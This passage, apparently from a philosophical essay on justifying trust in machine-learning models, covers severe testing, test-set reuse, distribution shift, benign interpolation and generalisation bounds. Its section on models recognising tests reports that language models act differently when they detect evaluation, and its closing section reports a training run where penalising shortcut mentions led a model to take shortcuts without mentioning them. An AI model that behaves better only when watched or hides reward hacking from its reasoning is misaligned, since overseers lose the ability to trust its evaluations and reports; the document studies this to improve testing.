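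Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that training itself involves falsification. A network's random initial settings amount to a first hypothesis. Training adjusts these settings step by step, and on this account each new hypothesis replaces the old one if its training error is lower. The architecture stays fixed, like the background knowledge that scientists leave unquestioned during an experiment.

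This is an illuminating description of training, although standard methods work from small batches of data and take each step whether or not the total error falls. But it is a weak justification, because the program that only stored its training images would pass every such comparison. Buchholz and Raidl themselves point out that scientists seek new evidence, whereas a network is usually trained on the same data repeatedly, and they suggest giving networks a stream of new and difficult cases.

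### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives a more exact account of what makes a test demanding in *Excursion 1 Tour I (2nd stop)* (2018), an excerpt from the book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*. On this account, passing a test is evidence for a claim if the test was highly capable of finding flaws in the claim and found few or none. In Mayo's example, Mayo stood on three scales before and after a trip to Britain. All three showed a gain of at least four pounds, although their readings for three one-pound books hadn't changed. A fault in the scales would very probably have shown up, so the readings are evidence about Mayo's weight now. It would be absurd to conclude only that this procedure rarely errs in the long run.

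This offers a way to get from a guarantee about a procedure to a conclusion about one result, a step that Sterkenburg left open. Error probabilities matter in the particular case because they measure how well the test could have exposed a mistake. Applied to the hospital's result, the idea distinguishes between claims that the single figure of 5% does not separate.

| Claim | Chance of 100 or fewer errors if the claim is only just false |
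|---|---|
| True risk is below 8% | less than 1 in 10 million |
| True risk is below 6% | 3% |
| True risk is below 5.5% | 18% |

The test is very strong evidence that the true risk is below 8% and rather weak evidence that it is below 5.5%.

A Bayesian can object that these figures leave out prior knowledge. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 programs, ten with a true risk far below 6% and 990 with a true risk of exactly 6%. About 30 of the 990 will pass by luck, making 100 errors or fewer, so most programs that pass will not meet the standard. The severity of the test does not depend on the proportion of programs that meet the standard. Someone who knows that proportion should use it, but a hospital with a new kind of program seldom knows it.

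Severity is most useful for claims that go beyond the error rate. The networks that Zech and colleagues trained on images from two hospitals could have scored well on new images from those hospitals by recognising which hospital each image came from. A network that ignored the lungs might have passed, so this was not a severe test of the claim that the network detects pneumonia. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies Mayo's idea to this sort of problem. It treats the claim that an algorithm predicts what it is supposed to predict as a scientific hypothesis, and constructs a test that the algorithm would very probably fail if the claim were false.

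The same difficulty arises in psychology. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on Mayo's blog, discusses an argument by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues that there is remarkably weak evidence that neural networks recognise objects in images in a similar way to people. Many researchers have inferred this similarity because the networks are about as accurate as people, but we would also expect high accuracy from many networks that work differently.

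### Many models, one test set

The error bar is valid only if nobody used the test images to choose the program. Mayo illustrates the problem with a Texan who fires at a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes. Suppose the engineers have 100 programs, each with a true risk of 6%, and report the one that does best on the 2,000 images. If the programs err independently, its measured error rate will typically be about 4.7%.

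If the engineers fixed all 100 programs in advance, the union bound corrects for this by widening the margin from 3.0 points to 4.6. But engineers usually see each program's score before they build the next. Each score can take 2,001 values, so after 99 scores the hundredth program could be any of up to 2,001⁹⁹ programs. A union bound that covers them all widens its margin to about 43 points, which guarantees almost nothing about its accuracy.

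Machine learning research is organised around reusing test data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says that a predictive benchmark consists of a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The American defence research agency DARPA helped make such benchmarks the norm, and researchers may compete on the same evaluation data for years.

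*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) suggests that reusing test sets does less damage than the worst case. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, by an even larger margin. If reuse had caused the drop in accuracy, those gains should have shrunk or vanished. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

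In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the difficulty of old and new images. They estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. The leaderboards, then, had ranked the models of that period fairly well, but the accuracy figures depended on details of data collection that careful researchers had tried and failed to reproduce.

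### Wrong labels and weak groups

Wrong labels in a test set matter most for good models, because they account for a larger share of a model's recorded errors as the model improves.

A test can contain many faulty questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested language models with questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of close variants. They first dropped any family if fewer than three in four people could solve its original question. They then audited the remaining 251 families and discarded 115 because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, problems with automatic grading or variants that changed the task.

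Even with perfect labels, an average can hide a group for which the program does badly. In the hospital's test, only 30 of the 50 flags on bedside images were correct. Hoeffding's margin for 50 cases is 19 points, so the true share of correct flags on such images could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 79%. A test large enough for the whole hospital may be far too small for the ward where the program matters most. The engineers would also have to think to check bedside images separately, and the overall error rate gives them no reason to.

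### When the source changes

Two million images from the first hospital would be enough to estimate the program's true risk there to within a tenth of a percentage point, but its true risk at the second hospital would remain unknown. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) cites a program for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that had performed as well as certified specialists. In clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light. People can also change the source of the data in response to a model, as when loan applicants learn what raises their score and act on it.

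Freiesleben and Grote propose a definition of robustness that makes claims about such changes testable. One has to name a target that should stay stable, a modifier that might disturb it, the range of changes to consider and a tolerance. If T is the target's original value and T_m its value after someone sets the modifier to m, the target is robust when

distance(T, T_m) ≤ tolerance, for every m in the range.

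Suppose the target is the program's error rate, the modifier is the scanner, the range is the three scanners that the second hospital owns, and the tolerance is 3 percentage points. If the error rate is 5% at the first hospital and 5%, 6% and 9% on the three scanners, the program is not robust, because the worst scanner raises the error rate by 4 points. This holds even if the hospital uses that scanner for only one patient in a hundred, in which case the average error rate would hardly change. Robustness treats all changes in the range alike, whereas estimates of uncertainty weight them by their probability.

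A program that misread 40% of images everywhere would satisfy this definition, so the hospital needs the ordinary test as well. Freiesleben and Grote regard success on new cases from the same source as necessary but not sufficient. They also accept, citing the no-free-lunch theorems, that no program is robust to every possible change. A robustness claim therefore covers only a list of changes, which people have to draw up from what they know about scanners, patients and disease. Grote and colleagues begin with the worry that models fail in unexpected ways once people deploy them. Robustness claims only partly address this worry, because testing three scanners doesn't protect against failures nobody expected.

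A good average score on held-out data doesn't establish how well a model will perform when the data shift. A Google team trained 50 models by the same process. According to CLN Stat, a newsletter for clinical laboratories, the models performed about equally well on the original data but very differently in stress tests. A buyer could not have used the original scores to choose among them.

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that MIT researchers found that the model with the best average performance in one setting could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. So the model with the best record at one hospital might be the worst available for most patients at another.

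Adding the second hospital's images to the training data can make a model less accurate for some groups. *When More is Less* (2023) examined chest X-rays from four hospitals and measured accuracy in whichever group a model served worst. This accuracy often fell after training on a second hospital's images, even when the evaluation included that hospital, probably because a model trained on two sources can rely on differences between them. Balancing the training data so that both hospitals had the same rate of disease often helped, but not always. A hospital that retrains a model on its own patients therefore has to test it again on each group.

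### Average and consistent performance

A single error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Unlike the pneumonia program, a language model may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Kelly and colleagues measured this on the 136 families of four questions that remained after their audit. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, then estimated the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 answers in all. A model that answered one of the four questions correctly five times out of six and never missed the others scored one third for that family.

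The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The table's last column shows what the stricter score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16, if errors fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
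| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models were much more consistent than they would have been if their errors were random, because their failures clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed every time and half from questions it missed only sometimes. Two models with the same average can therefore differ greatly in how often they complete a long task without a mistake. The average is the right figure for someone who asks a single question, but it can greatly overstate or understate the chance of completing a chain of 16 steps that all have to succeed.

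These percentages are not error rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed. The exam therefore doesn't represent what people usually ask, but this selection makes it a good test, in Mayo's sense, of the claim that a model can be relied on for easy questions. They also keep 432 of the 544 questions private, since a model trained on the answers could pass without having the ability being tested.

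### Models that recognise a test

Every inference from a test assumes that the model responds to test cases as it would to similar cases in use. An X-ray classifier will do so unless the test images carry some distinguishing mark. Test questions for language models often carry such marks, including tidy wording or an implausible situation. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On the ranking measure that Zech and colleagues used, where 0.5 is chance, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92.

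A model's ability to spot a test does no harm unless it changes the model's behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) gives causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as hiding what they have done, when their written reasoning shows awareness of an evaluation.

If a model misbehaves in 1% of cases that look like tests and in 10% of cases that don't, a test set made up only of the first kind will give a rate that settles at 1%. Adding more of these cases will only narrow the error bar around the wrong number. The test is also not severe, because a model that misbehaved only in use would pass it. Testers can draw their cases from real use, or remove the cues that make a case look like a test, one at a time, and see whether the results change. If they change, the original score describes the model's behaviour under test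 conditions and can't be used to estimate its behaviour in use.

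## Whether the accounts fit deep neural networks

Deep neural networks pass their input through many layers of calculations, each with adjustable settings. They often have more settings than training cases, and engineers commonly train them until they make no training errors. The classical guarantees don't cover a hypothesis class that can fit anything, yet many of these networks predict new cases well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call this combination of perfect fit and good prediction benign interpolation. A held-out test can show that it has happened, but the test doesn't explain why anyone should have expected it.

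### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) posed the problem with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and ships. They then replaced the labels of all 50,000 training images with random ones and trained the same kinds of network again, without adjusting the training procedure. The new labels had no connection with the pictures, so there was nothing to learn.

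| Network | Training labels | Regularisation | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (designed for images) | Real | On | 100% | 89% |
| Small Inception | Real | Off | 100% | 86% |
| Small Inception | Random | Off | 100% | 10% |
| Three plain layers | Real | Off | 100% | 52% |
| Three plain layers | Random | Off | 100% | 10% |

The networks memorised the random labels perfectly, taking only a little longer than they took to learn the real ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with two layers and 2n + d settings can fit any labelling of n cases, where d is the number of values describing each case. For their CIFAR-10 images that comes to about 102,000 settings, and the small Inception network had 1.6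 million.

The random labels rule out one defence of the classical theory, which is that training reaches only a small part of the hypothesis class and that this part has low capacity. A uniform convergence guarantee holds for every possible source of data, including one that labels pictures at random. On that source, the network had a training error of zero and a true risk of about 90%, so its generalisation gap (true risk minus training error) was about 90 points. Any bound on the gap that holds for every source therefore cannot be much below 90 points for this procedure with 50,000 images. A better guarantee has to use some fact about the real photographs and their labels.

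The other classical explanation is regularisation. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues switched off both weight decay, which penalises large weights, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Accuracy on new images fell by only 3 points. On ImageNet, switching off all regularisation cut accuracy from 78% to 60%, where random guessing would score 0.1%. They concluded that regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap between training and test accuracy. The 18-point loss on ImageNet matters in practice, but data augmentation alone brought accuracy back to 73%. Augmentation probably helps less by favouring simpler models than by adding knowledge, for example that a cat in a different part of the picture is still a cat.

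### Why the gap can't shrink to zero

Perfect fit causes a further problem when some labels are wrong. Suppose the hospital's radiologists make enough random mistakes that even the best possible function would disagree with 3% of their labels. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero, but its true risk, measured against labels of the same kind, can't be below 3%. In general, if q is the lowest true risk that any function could have, and h fits the training data perfectly, then

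L(h) − L_S(h) = L(h) ≥ q.

Any valid bound on the gap must therefore be at least q, however many images the engineers collect. Uniform convergence requires the margin to shrink towards zero as the amount of data grows, so it can't hold for a procedure that always fits noisy labels perfectly.

Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that any bound on the gap would be vacuous in such cases. That is too strong if there is little noise, since a guarantee that the gap was at most 5 points would be useful to a hospital. But the engineers can no longer tell from the training error that they have chosen a bad class. The table shows accuracies of 89%, 52% and 10%, all with zero training error.

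### Double descent

According to the classical picture, error on new cases first falls as capacity grows, because the class includes better functions, and then rises as the algorithm starts to fit noise. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to double descent, a pattern that can appear if capacity keeps growing. The error peaks near the point where the class is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

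A small example shows how extra settings can help. Suppose a linear model is trained on one case, whose outcome is 2. If the model uses a single feature, whose value in this case is 0.1, its coefficient has to be 20. A new case with the value 0.3 then gets the prediction 6. Suppose the model also has a second feature, which equals 1 in both cases. Infinitely many pairs of coefficients now fit the training case. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.2 and 1.98, which gives a prediction of 2.04 for the new case. The larger model has more ways to fit the data, so it can avoid extreme coefficients.

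Standard training makes this choice by default. Zhang and colleagues show this for a linear model whose coefficients start at zero. Each training step adds a multiple of some training case's features to the coefficients, so if training reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. But whether 2.04 is a better prediction than 6 depends on how the outcome actually relates to the features. If the outcome is 20 times the first feature, the smaller model is right.

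Double descent also occurs outside neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces it with a linear model and traces it to work published in 1989. Alicia Curth and colleagues have argued that the second descent disappears for several simpler methods if we count the parameters a method effectively uses. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this criticism doesn't address deep learning.

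### A preference for simple functions

The most common explanation of benign interpolation is that training tends to pick a simple function from the many that fit the data. Belkin describes the preferred function as the smoothest and calls the principle a very pure form of Occam's razor. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) instead argues that networks are biased towards functions with short descriptions. Peter Bartlett and colleagues found that, in linear models and simplified networks, the fitted function is the sum of a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the noise. In the hospital's case, a mislabelled X-ray would produce a spike so narrow that hardly any new patient's image would fall inside it.

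Wilson doubts that the preference comes mainly from the training method. Researchers have repeatedly drawn a network's settings at random until they found some with a low training error, and these networks predicted about as well as normally trained ones. This suggests that the vast majority of settings that fit the data also predict well.

Sterkenburg and colleagues don't deny that training has such a preference, but they argue that it doesn't explain good prediction. The classical theorems connect the capacity of a class with a small gap, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function, whether that means smoothness, small coefficients or a short description. In their view, the name "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method.

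An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports them. Using a linear method on images of handwritten digits, they found that transforming the images beforehand halved the error on new digits, from 1.2% to 0.6%. But the size of the coefficients, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares, rose from about 220 to 390, so the model that looked simpler by this measure made more errors. If coefficients for different features aren't comparable, that also confirms that how simple a function looks depends on how we describe it.

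The objection seems right, and it is harder to avoid when a model fits its training data perfectly. The training error is then zero, so the gap equals the true risk, and a guarantee of a small gap is also a guarantee of accuracy. Classical theory could guarantee a small gap without assuming that the class contained an accurate model. But no guarantee of accuracy holds for every source, so an explanation of benign interpolation has to include an assumption about the data.

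Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several candidates. One is that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as such a general claim. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. A third, narrower candidate comes from Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argue that natural images have a particular statistical structure that deep networks are good at finding. Damien Teney and colleagues similarly argue that the bias of standard networks suits images but not tabular data.

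Sterkenburg and colleagues call the local answer something of a retreat from a general principle. But a model-relative justification always required engineers to supply an assumption that suited their problem. Engineers who assumed straight lines chose that assumption deliberately, whereas nobody designed a network's preference, and nobody can yet say exactly what it is.

### Bounds that weight functions

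Wilson replies that older theory already covers these cases. He recommends keeping a very flexible class of functions and adding a soft preference, which favours some functions without excluding any. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with penalties that grow with the power of x. When the data points lie on a straight line, it fits a straight line, but it can also fit pure noise.

The corresponding guarantee is the one behind structural risk minimisation (SRM), with each function h treated as a class of its own. Each h gets a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data, and the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

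L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

The weights don't have to represent anyone's beliefs or play any part in training, and badly chosen weights only loosen the bound. Wilson favours weights based on file size. If it takes C bits to store the trained network, one can choose the weights so that ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. The engineers can train the network however they like, count its training errors, measure the file and calculate the bound.

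The table does this for a network that fits all 10,000 of the hospital's training images, with δ = 5%.

| File size | Upper bound on true risk |
|---|---|
| 32 million bits (a million settings, 32 bits each) | 3,330% |
| 10,000 bits | 59% |
| 1,000 bits | 19% |
| 100 bits | 6% |

The raw file of a large network can't be used because it gives a bound above 100%, which is vacuous. The second row is roughly the best bound that a network that had memorised random labels could get, since almost no random labelling of 10,000 images fits into a noticeably smaller file. So this bound, unlike one based on VC dimension, can distinguish learning from memorising. Zhang and colleagues later proposed this ability as a test for any measure meant to explain why networks predict well.

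PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend this idea from single functions to a distribution Q over functions. They limit the average true risk under Q, replacing ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, plus a small correction in some versions. Suppose Q is spread evenly over 1,000 functions, and P gives each a weight of one in a million. The divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9, whereas the term for one of these functions alone would be ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. This helps with networks because many nearby parameter settings give nearly the same answers, so there is no need to specify every digit of each parameter.

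The theory covers benign interpolation less well when labels are noisy. If 3% of the hospital's labels are wrong at random, a network that fits all 10,000 has to store which ones are wrong, which takes at least about 1,900 bits. The bound on its true risk is then at least 26%. Adding images doesn't lower the bound, because the file has to grow in proportion. A sharper version for functions with no training errors gives about 13%. Wilson is right that such figures beat chance, but if the network's true risk were 5%, they would leave much of its success unexplained.

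Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible, which is again an assumption about the problem. This is a good objection to the bounds as an explanation, since they don't explain why a compressible network can sort real X-rays, but a weaker one to the bounds as a justification. Once the engineers have measured the file, the bound needs only the i.i.d. assumption and weights fixed in advance. They don't have to assume that the world is simple, and Sterkenburg defends SRM on much the same ground. But they don't get SRM's other guarantee, of a nearly best function, because ordinary training doesn't minimise the bound.

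### From Gaussian processes to language models

Informative bounds for very flexible methods have existed for more than twenty years. In *PAC-Bayesian Generalisation Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2002), Seeger applied McAllester's theorem to Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method that can be even more flexible than a neural network. Seeger tried the bounds on a real-world task and wrote in a technical report that year that they could be very tight for training samples of moderate size.

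Non-vacuous bounds for neural networks took longer. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) credits Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy with obtaining them for practical networks in 2017, though they were not yet tight. By 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues had shown with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters had an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

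Lotfi and colleagues also produced the first such bounds for large language models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) says they first treated each document as one data point, and later each token, the word or piece of a word that a model predicts at each step. Counting tokens gives far more data points, but they depend on one another, so the proof needs a different inequality. These bounds may not cover the model people use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that the bound for LLaMA 2 applies to a version with each parameter rounded to 2 bits.

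Some of the bounds are also very weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 13.6 bits per token for the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B, where random guessing would score 18.0. This bound guarantees performance only equivalent to narrowing the next token down to about 12,000 equally likely candidates out of some 256,000.

The strongest result for language models so far concerns fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program can check. They then trained a second copy to imitate the first while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five values. The changes to the second copy were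 on average 14,796 times more compressible than those to the first, and the second copy kept 84% to 97% of the first's accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy, and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy.

The file here contains only the changes, because the original model is taken as given. If that model had already been trained on some of the questions, many of which come from public datasets, the guarantee would be too optimistic. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the source of the questions changes, unless someone has labelled data from the new source. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that far larger models can be compressed enough. They used between 439,000 and 2.5 million tasks per subject. A held-out test on 4,096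 fresh tasks would have had a margin of about 2 points without any compression, so such bounds are mainly useful for showing what training data alone can support.

### Accessible instead of simple

Ebtekar and colleagues think statistical theory alone can't solve the puzzle, because we can prove that a learner won't overfit or that it won't underfit, but not both. A small class of models keeps the gap between training and test error small, but may not contain a good model. A universal class with a soft preference is sure to contain one, but nothing guarantees that the learner will find it unless the preference suits the problem.

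Ebtekar and colleagues look to algorithmic information theory for the right preference, and propose favouring programs that are easily accessible given what the learner already has. The bound that Zhu and colleagues calculate has a similar structure, since it doesn't count the length of a four-billion-parameter model that the learner already has. Favouring accessible programs is a more definite proposal than favouring "simplicity", and Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate their ideal predictor. But no computer can run that predictor, and their theorem would explain the success of real networks only if someone proved that training comes close enough to it.

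### Which justifications the puzzle affects

The puzzle most weakens the model-relative justification. If engineers treat everything a large network can compute as their hypothesis class, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) gives no useful guarantee that the trained model is nearly the best in the class or that its training error is informative. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald's result about cross-validation still holds, because engineers who train 20 networks on half their data and use the other half to choose between them are choosing from 20 fixed functions, however rich the class each came from.

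Held-out tests are unaffected, since their error bars never depended on the hypothesis class. Testing the networks trained on random labels immediately showed that they did not generalize. Regret bounds are also unaffected, because a forecaster can be compared with networks even if no one knows how they work. Reliabilists need a process to be reliable but don't need to explain why it is, though they can no longer treat low training error as much evidence of reliability.

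Bayesian coherence permits a prior over an unlimited range of functions, so it is compatible with a model that fits its training data perfectly. Wilson shows that a Gaussian process can fit CIFAR-10 perfectly with some of the labels altered and still predict reasonably well. But hardly any engineer holds the beliefs that a network's inductive bias would represent, so coherence gives engineers little reason to trust the network.

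To settle the dispute, researchers would have to identify a property of the data that they can measure without training a network, and prove that ordinary training on data with that property leads to a true risk close to the measured test error. The guarantee must not hold for the same images with random labels. Batterman and Woodward's statistical structure is a candidate for images. Researchers could test it by removing that structure from photographs while keeping the categories distinguishable, then training the same networks on the results. If the networks still predicted just as well, the structure would not explain their accuracy.

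## What each account asks of a training procedure

Engineers have to build networks before anyone can fully explain why networks predict well. For the pneumonia program, they must decide which images to collect, which hypothesis class to use, how strongly to regularise, how many models to keep and when to stop training. People who favour different justifications will give them different advice.

Which images matter depends on the justification. The guarantees for ERM require training images from the same source as future patients, so a hospital that plans to use the program should contribute its own. A hospital that relies on regret bounds doesn't need a training set, but it needs every competing program's prediction and the true diagnosis for each new patient. Bayesian engineers can learn from images of any origin if they record whatever would make them treat two images differently, such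 as the scanner. Reliabilists want accurate labels and images that cover the whole range of patients the program is meant for. Anyone who relies on a held-out test has to set some images aside first.

| Justification | Hypothesis class | Models kept | When to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee relative to a class | As small as knowledge of pneumonia allows | One | At the lowest training error, plus any penalty |
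| Regret bound | Any rivals whose predictions the hospital can see | All | Never |
| Bayesian coherence | Everything the engineers think possible | All, weighted by probability | When the beliefs reflect all the data |
| Reliabilism | Whatever has worked on similar images | One, with others for comparison | When the indicators are good enough |
| Held-out test | Any | One | At any time before the test |

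Ebtekar and colleagues use a puzzle to show that the advice to keep the class small is incomplete. An unknown function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. One class contains every rule that gives the remainder when ax + b is divided by 19. Another contains every rule that gives the remainder when x³ − 4x² + ax + b is divided by 19. Both have 361 members, and each has a member that fits all three observations. Learning theory gives both classes the same guarantee, so the preference for the first must come from somewhere else.

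A held-out test can be used with any class, as the table shows, but it can't replace an inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a statistician who draws functions at random from those that fit the training data until one passes the test. With 20 test images and two labels, it would take about a million draws to find a function that labeled every test image correctly, and that function would still do no better than chance on new images. Testers therefore need a training procedure with a useful bias, though they don't have to know what the bias is.

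The accounts also differ on regularisation. Structural risk minimisation and Bayesian priors both fix the penalty before anyone sees the data. Suppose the engineers find that halving the penalty lowers the error on validation images. A tester will halve it and check the result on fresh images. Strict Bayesians can't revise their prior to suit the data, so they would have needed to spread their prior over several penalties from the start.

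### A large network or a small class

Suppose the engineers train two models on the same 10,000 images. One is the best of 1,000 simple rules, with a training error of 12%, and the other is a very large network with a training error of zero. Using only the training data, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rule's true risk is below 14.3%. The corresponding bound for the network is useless because the network's capacity is so large.

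The engineers then test both models on 2,000 validation images held out of training. The rule gets 12% wrong and the network 5%. The margin for two fixed functions is 3.3 points, so the network's true risk is at most 8.3% and the rule's is at least 8.7%. The network now has the better guarantee as well as the better score. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a validation set can in some ways make any class effectively small, because the engineers choose among only the few functions they test on it. Sterkenburg, who defends the preference for simple classes, also notes that practitioners normally check the chosen function on an independent test set.

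When there are enough labelled images to set some aside for testing, doing so gives a narrower margin than relying on a small class of rules. If a disease is so rare that the engineers have only 60 labelled images, setting aside half of them gives a margin of 25 points, while using all 60 to choose among ten rules gives 22. Both margins are too wide to be much use, so the engineers would have to rely mainly on what doctors know.

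The small class might also do better at the second hospital, where neither guarantee applies. The ranking could reverse there if the rules use only lung measurements and the network has learned to recognise scanners.

### Anatomy and the bitter lesson

Medical knowledge can also go into the design of the network. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* discusses an early example from 1989, when Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. They reasoned that a feature detector that helps in one part of an image will probably help in other parts, so they used the same weights in many positions. For example, a detector that reads 5-by-5 patches fits in 144 positions in a 16-by-16 image, and sharing its weights across them reduces the number needed from 3,600 to 25. LeCun and colleagues gave the resulting lower VC dimension as a reason to expect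 good results on new digits.

Engineers call this design a convolutional network. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compare it to a network without such restrictions but with an infinitely strong prior over its weights. No amount of data can overturn such a prior, so training can't correct the design if its assumptions are wrong. For example, a bright patch on a chest X-ray is normal where the heart is but suspicious in the lung, so a program that ignored position altogether would confuse the two.

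Engineers have to defend each assumption about anatomy that they build into the program. They might make it compare the left lung with the right, since pneumonia often affects only one. If this assumption holds for the patients, the program will need fewer images. But it may miss people who have pneumonia in both lungs.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have greatly outperformed methods that build in researchers' own knowledge, mainly because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers build in their knowledge because it helps within a typical project, when the available computation hardly changes. Sutton's evidence includes networks that assumed little more than convolution yet performed far better than systems with hand-designed image features. Ebtekar and colleagues add that designs with even less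 built-in structure have since largely replaced convolutional networks.

This record is impressive, but expecting it to hold for the hospital is another induction. A hospital that will never have more than 10,000 images is closer to Sutton's short-term researcher, who benefits from built-in knowledge, unless it can start from a network that someone else has trained on millions of images.

Reliabilists have evidence on both sides, since Durán counts both expert knowledge and past success as indicators of reliability. Oh and Jin hold that a model's record of matching the phenomenon, not its internal organisation, entitles people to believe its outputs. On that view, built-in anatomy justifies trust only if it reduces errors.

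The general network, built without the anatomy, still relies on assumptions, because it has an inductive bias that nobody can fully state. Radiologists can't compare that bias with what they know, whereas they can easily criticise the decision to compare the two lungs. A reasonable compromise is to build in anatomical knowledge as a soft preference that enough contrary images can override. The engineers can also use this knowledge to choose test cases, such as patients with pneumonia in both lungs, without limiting what the network can learn.

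### Rivals and late diagnoses

A hospital that keeps ten programs and reweights them after every patient has a regret of at most 34 over 1,000 patients. This assumes that doctors confirm each diagnosis before the next patient arrives, which they often can't do.

The hospital can cope with the delay by running several copies of the forecaster in rotation. If every result arrives within ten patients, it can run ten copies and give each of them every tenth patient. Each copy then has all its earlier results by the time of its next prediction. Each handles 100 patients, so its regret is at most √(100 × ln 10 / 2), or 10.7, and the total for the ten copies is at most 107. If results take 100 patients to arrive, the hospital needs 100 copies and the bound rises to 339, or about 0.34 per patient, which is too weak to rule out following a bad program for most of the year. With this method, a delay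 of D patients multiplies the bound by √D.

Several programs can still be useful when results arrive late. The hospital can average the ten predictions, and a radiologist can look again at any patient on whom the programs disagree. But the hospital can't shift weight towards the best program without knowing which one that is. If diagnoses take months and one program was clearly ahead on the validation images, the hospital should probably use only that program, or fix the weights from the validation results as a Bayesian would.

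### Training on a sign of good behaviour

People who judge a model by observed signs of good behaviour face a problem if those signs are also used in training. Suppose an explanation tool shows that a pneumonia network responds to the letters at the edge of an X-ray, and the engineers penalise the network whenever the tool highlights those letters. The network might learn to rely on the lungs, or on some trace of the scanner that the tool doesn't detect. Either change would remove the penalty, so the absence of highlighted letters would no longer be good evidence that the network relies on the lungs.

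Something similar happened at Google with a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Such models sometimes take shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, and they often mention this in their reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), mentions of shortcuts fell by 61% over a small training run that was not part of any production model. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly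 constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

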